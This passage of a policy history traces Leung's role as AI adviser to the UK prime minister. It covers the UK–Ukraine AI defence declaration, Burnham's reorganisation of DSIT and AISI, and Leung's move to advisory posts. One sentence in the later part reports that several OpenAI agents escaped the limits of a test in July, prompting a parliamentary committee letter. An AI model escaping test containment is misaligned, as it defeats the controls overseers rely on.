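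The formal commitments are weaker. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent between the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, the two leaders planned cooperation between their governments, between companies and between researchers. They put senior defence officials in charge of delivery and promised further arrangements "within the next few months". They also stated that the declaration creates no legally binding obligations.

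The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* criticised the agreement for having no budget, timetable or milestones. It argued that the results would depend on whether Britain's defence establishment, which has been slow to buy from start-ups, placed contracts. It also reported that neither side had published the text, although the British government put it online on the day of the signing. The text largely supports the criticism, with no budget and only a loose promise about timing. Access to the data is still a gain for Britain, and the pilots suggest that both sides meant to use it.

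Neither government document names Leung, and neither do the reports by the Kyiv Independent and The Next Web. The British press release quoted Burnham, the defence secretary Wes Streeting and Narayan, who a month later credited Leung with securing the deal. Her absence from these sources is only weak evidence against his claim, because governments rarely name the officials who negotiate their agreements. As AI minister, Narayan was well placed to know what she had done, but he was also thanking a departing colleague, and people tend to be generous on such occasions.

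The UK's military cooperation with Ukraine also began before Leung became adviser. The two countries signed a 100-year partnership in January 2025. In March 2026, while Starmer was still prime minister, the UK government (2026) announced an AI Centre of Excellence in Kyiv as part of a new military partnership. Leung most likely helped bring about the August agreement, perhaps in an important way, but the public evidence does not show whether she proposed it, negotiated it or advised those who did.

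## The change of prime minister and the end of the appointment, June to December 2026

Keir Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, and Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister on 20 July. Leung stayed on as adviser under him for about ten weeks. Within days of taking office, Burnham abolished DSIT and moved AISI into his own office, so Number 10 relied less on an adviser to connect it with the institute.

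### AI in Burnham's plans

Starmer had often said that economic growth, his main aim, would rely partly on AI. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham talked more about the cost of living, social care and moving power out of London. Before Burnham took office, the technology journalist Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself and was trying to fit it into existing plans for decentralisation and public services. Several people told Manthorpe that the team thought the government was already getting a lot right on AI. The team also wanted to reduce Britain's dependence on the United States, but had not yet decided how.

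That dependence had become more pressing during the handover. On 13 July the foreign policy think tank Chatham House noted that the American government had temporarily limited access to new models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says Burnham may be "less vocal" on technology than Starmer. Its advice to him includes building on AISI, which it says gives Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy".

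Neither Chatham House nor Manthorpe mentioned Leung or said whether Burnham meant to keep her. Manthorpe said Burnham's main advisers on AI were Antonio Weiss, a writer and academic, and Josh Simons, who had once worked for Meta and had judged the Number 10 hackathon with Leung. There were rumours that Simons would become Burnham's chief of staff, but the job went to James Purnell, a former Labour cabinet minister.

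Burnham does not seem to have brought his own AI adviser into Number 10 by September. *Who's Who In Andy Burnham's No 10?* (Rodgers, 2026) lists neither Simons nor Weiss among the new staff. Rodgers found that the policy team was still largely Starmer's and that Burnham had been slower to hire there than elsewhere. Varun Chandra had stayed as chief business adviser and Jonathan Powell as national security adviser, so it was not unusual for a senior adviser to stay on after the change of prime minister.

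### The July reorganisation

*No.10 appoints ‘expert adviser on structure and process’* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Burnham announced the end of DSIT barely a day into the job. Rishi Sunak had created the department three years earlier. The full arrangement spread DSIT's work more widely than the merger with the business department described in early coverage, such as Capacity's *Andy Burnham becomes UK Prime Minister* (2026).

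The enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over AI adoption and preparedness, along with policy on frontier and emerging technologies. The culture department got the government's AI incubator and the Government Digital Service, which had modernised public services online. In a statement on 21 July, Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, defended the change by arguing that technology and innovation belonged across government because they were the foundation of the whole economy rather than separate sectors of it.

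On 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced the changes that mattered most to Leung. Burnham was setting up an AI Taskforce to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. It would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also included Number 10, its new Manchester branch and the core of the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for AISI would move to the same office. The Cabinet Office cited the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as a model because it had been a strong unit that was clearly accountable to the prime minister.

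The new chair, Patrick Vallance, had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and, most recently, a science minister at DSIT. The new lines of responsibility were:

- Vallance, as chair, reports directly to the prime minister.
- The Taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is the most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who also leads it.
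- Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full cabinet minister. He belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the business department, as the address on a September letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee shows.
- Ollie Ilott, a director general in the civil service, leads the Taskforce's officials. His appointment came on 10 August, in Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).
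- AISI belongs to the same office as the Taskforce, where Louise Haigh is the senior minister. The Cabinet Office did not name the person to whom its director would report.

Ball thought AI policy was the most fragmented part of the new structure. He could not tell how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day, and he warned that Burnham might have spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Rachel Coldicutt, another consultant, expected tech policy to become less prominent for a while, and thought this might not be a bad thing after six breathless years.

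The criticism is fair for AI adoption, since the business department and the Taskforce could both claim responsibility for it. It applies much less to AISI, which had moved closer to the prime minister. AISI was also one of the more valuable things Burnham inherited. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They saw this kind of access as useful for national security and growth, and urged Burnham not to neglect it for his domestic agenda.

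DSIT's old tension between testing AI companies and courting them persisted after the move. Under Burnham, the business department took on the main responsibility for investment, which partly separated the two tasks. But AISI now shared an office with a Taskforce whose remit was to "unlock growth and prosperity" and transform public services. In its July announcement, the Cabinet Office gave AISI one sentence and did not mention the risks of AI. Only Narayan mentioned security, promising to "secure our country".

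### Leung's position after July

Leung lost one of her two bosses when the post of science and technology secretary ended along with DSIT. The Cabinet Office did not mention her in July, and the government does not appear to have published a new reporting line for her.

Her two jobs had linked Number 10 to an institute in another department. After the reorganisation, Number 10 had several other links to the institute. AISI was in the prime minister's own office, the AI minister attended Cabinet, and Vallance could go straight to Burnham. Ilott knew the institute well because he had been its founding director. Any of them could now tell Burnham if a test produced an alarming result.

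This probably made a personal adviser less necessary, though not redundant, because Vallance and Narayan had a programme to deliver and a prime minister may want advice from someone who will not have to defend the results. Leung's work may have become easier with both of her employers in the same programme instead of in two departments. There is no public account of how often she saw Burnham or what he asked of her. Rodgers did not include her in the guide to Burnham's Number 10, which is a small sign of a low profile, but the guide was mostly about political staff.

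MPs took their questions about AI safety to Narayan. On 4 September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to him about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July. Leung was well qualified to advise on this kind of incident, but Narayan, as the minister, had to answer to MPs about it.

### The notice of 23 September

The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September that Leung would step back from both full-time roles at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances", and gave no further explanation. The announcement is the clearest confirmation that she had remained the prime minister's adviser under Burnham, since it treats her as still in the post two months after he took office.

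Leung would become Vice-Chair of AISI and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce. She would also become a part-time Distinguished Visiting Fellow at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office put the two government posts in the headline and mentioned her departure only in the second paragraph.

In her new posts she stayed close to the same people, but her subject changed. Her remit as adviser had not mentioned safety, but from October she was to give "strategic advice on AI safety and security". She would also advise the Taskforce rather than the prime minister personally. The security post may have filled a gap, since the government had said little about security when it launched the Taskforce.

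The Cabinet Office did not give the hours, pay or length of either appointment. It promised a new adviser for the prime minister "in due course" but did not mention a new chief technology officer for AISI, although Leung was leaving that job the same day.

Burnham said that Britain was "better prepared for both the opportunities and challenges" of AI thanks to Leung, and that he was delighted she would continue her work in government. He had worked with her for only nine weeks and mentioned no particular achievement. Narayan, who had been a minister for a year, praised her "immense knowledge and skill" and her work on AISI, the Ukraine agreement and the Growth Zones. He called her experience "an invaluable asset" for her new roles.

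According to the Cabinet Office's summary of her work as adviser, she helped to shape the government's approach to advanced AI and supported work on the public sector, national security and economic growth. Neither minister mentioned national security, and it was not in her written remit of August 2025. Its inclusion is consistent with the agreement with Ukraine and AISI's focus, and suggests that her job expanded to include it, but the summary contains no examples.

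Little press comment on her departure is easy to find. Her predecessor's move to Anthropic had been the bigger story that month. A month later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful AI agents, but saw it "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Leung was by then AISI's vice-chair, so she still had a part in deciding its direction.

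### The search for a successor

On 22 October EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) summarised a Guardian report that Burnham was looking for an adviser on AI. The adviser would help the government prepare for AI's effect on work, amid concern about junior jobs in professional services and the graduates who normally fill them. The job would also cover frontier AI and AI in public services.

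This brief was more concrete than Leung's because it included jobs among the impacts to prepare for. It also left out the close link between AI and growth that both earlier versions of the post had included. Burnham wanted one separate adviser for growth and macroeconomic policy and another for the cost of living. Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe had heard that Burnham's team cared about AI mainly for its practical effects on people's lives, and the brief's emphasis on graduates and public services matches that.

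It is not certain that this was Leung's old job. EconoTimes said Starmer's departure had left the vacancies in the Number 10 policy unit, but Leung left ten weeks after Starmer, and the government had never publicly described her as a member of that unit. The simplest reading is that the new post would replace hers and that EconoTimes grouped it with other vacancies. But Burnham may have wanted an ordinary policy adviser inside the unit, with less independence than Leung and no second job at AISI.

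Meanwhile AI had become harder for Burnham to treat as secondary. In the summer Manthorpe had asked whether Burnham could still regard AI as "not a priority" after an AI shock. On 30 November Burnham told Parliament that the world was at an AI "tipping point", according to an AFP story in Digital Journal, *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). He said that attackers had used AI tools the week before in a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions.

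The same day, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Writing directly to the prime minister is easier from inside his own office, though the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

Burnham could also call on Vallance, and on Leung through her post at the Taskforce. But he does not appear to have named a new AI adviser by early December, more than nine weeks after Leung left the role. Starmer had taken about two weeks to replace Clifford.
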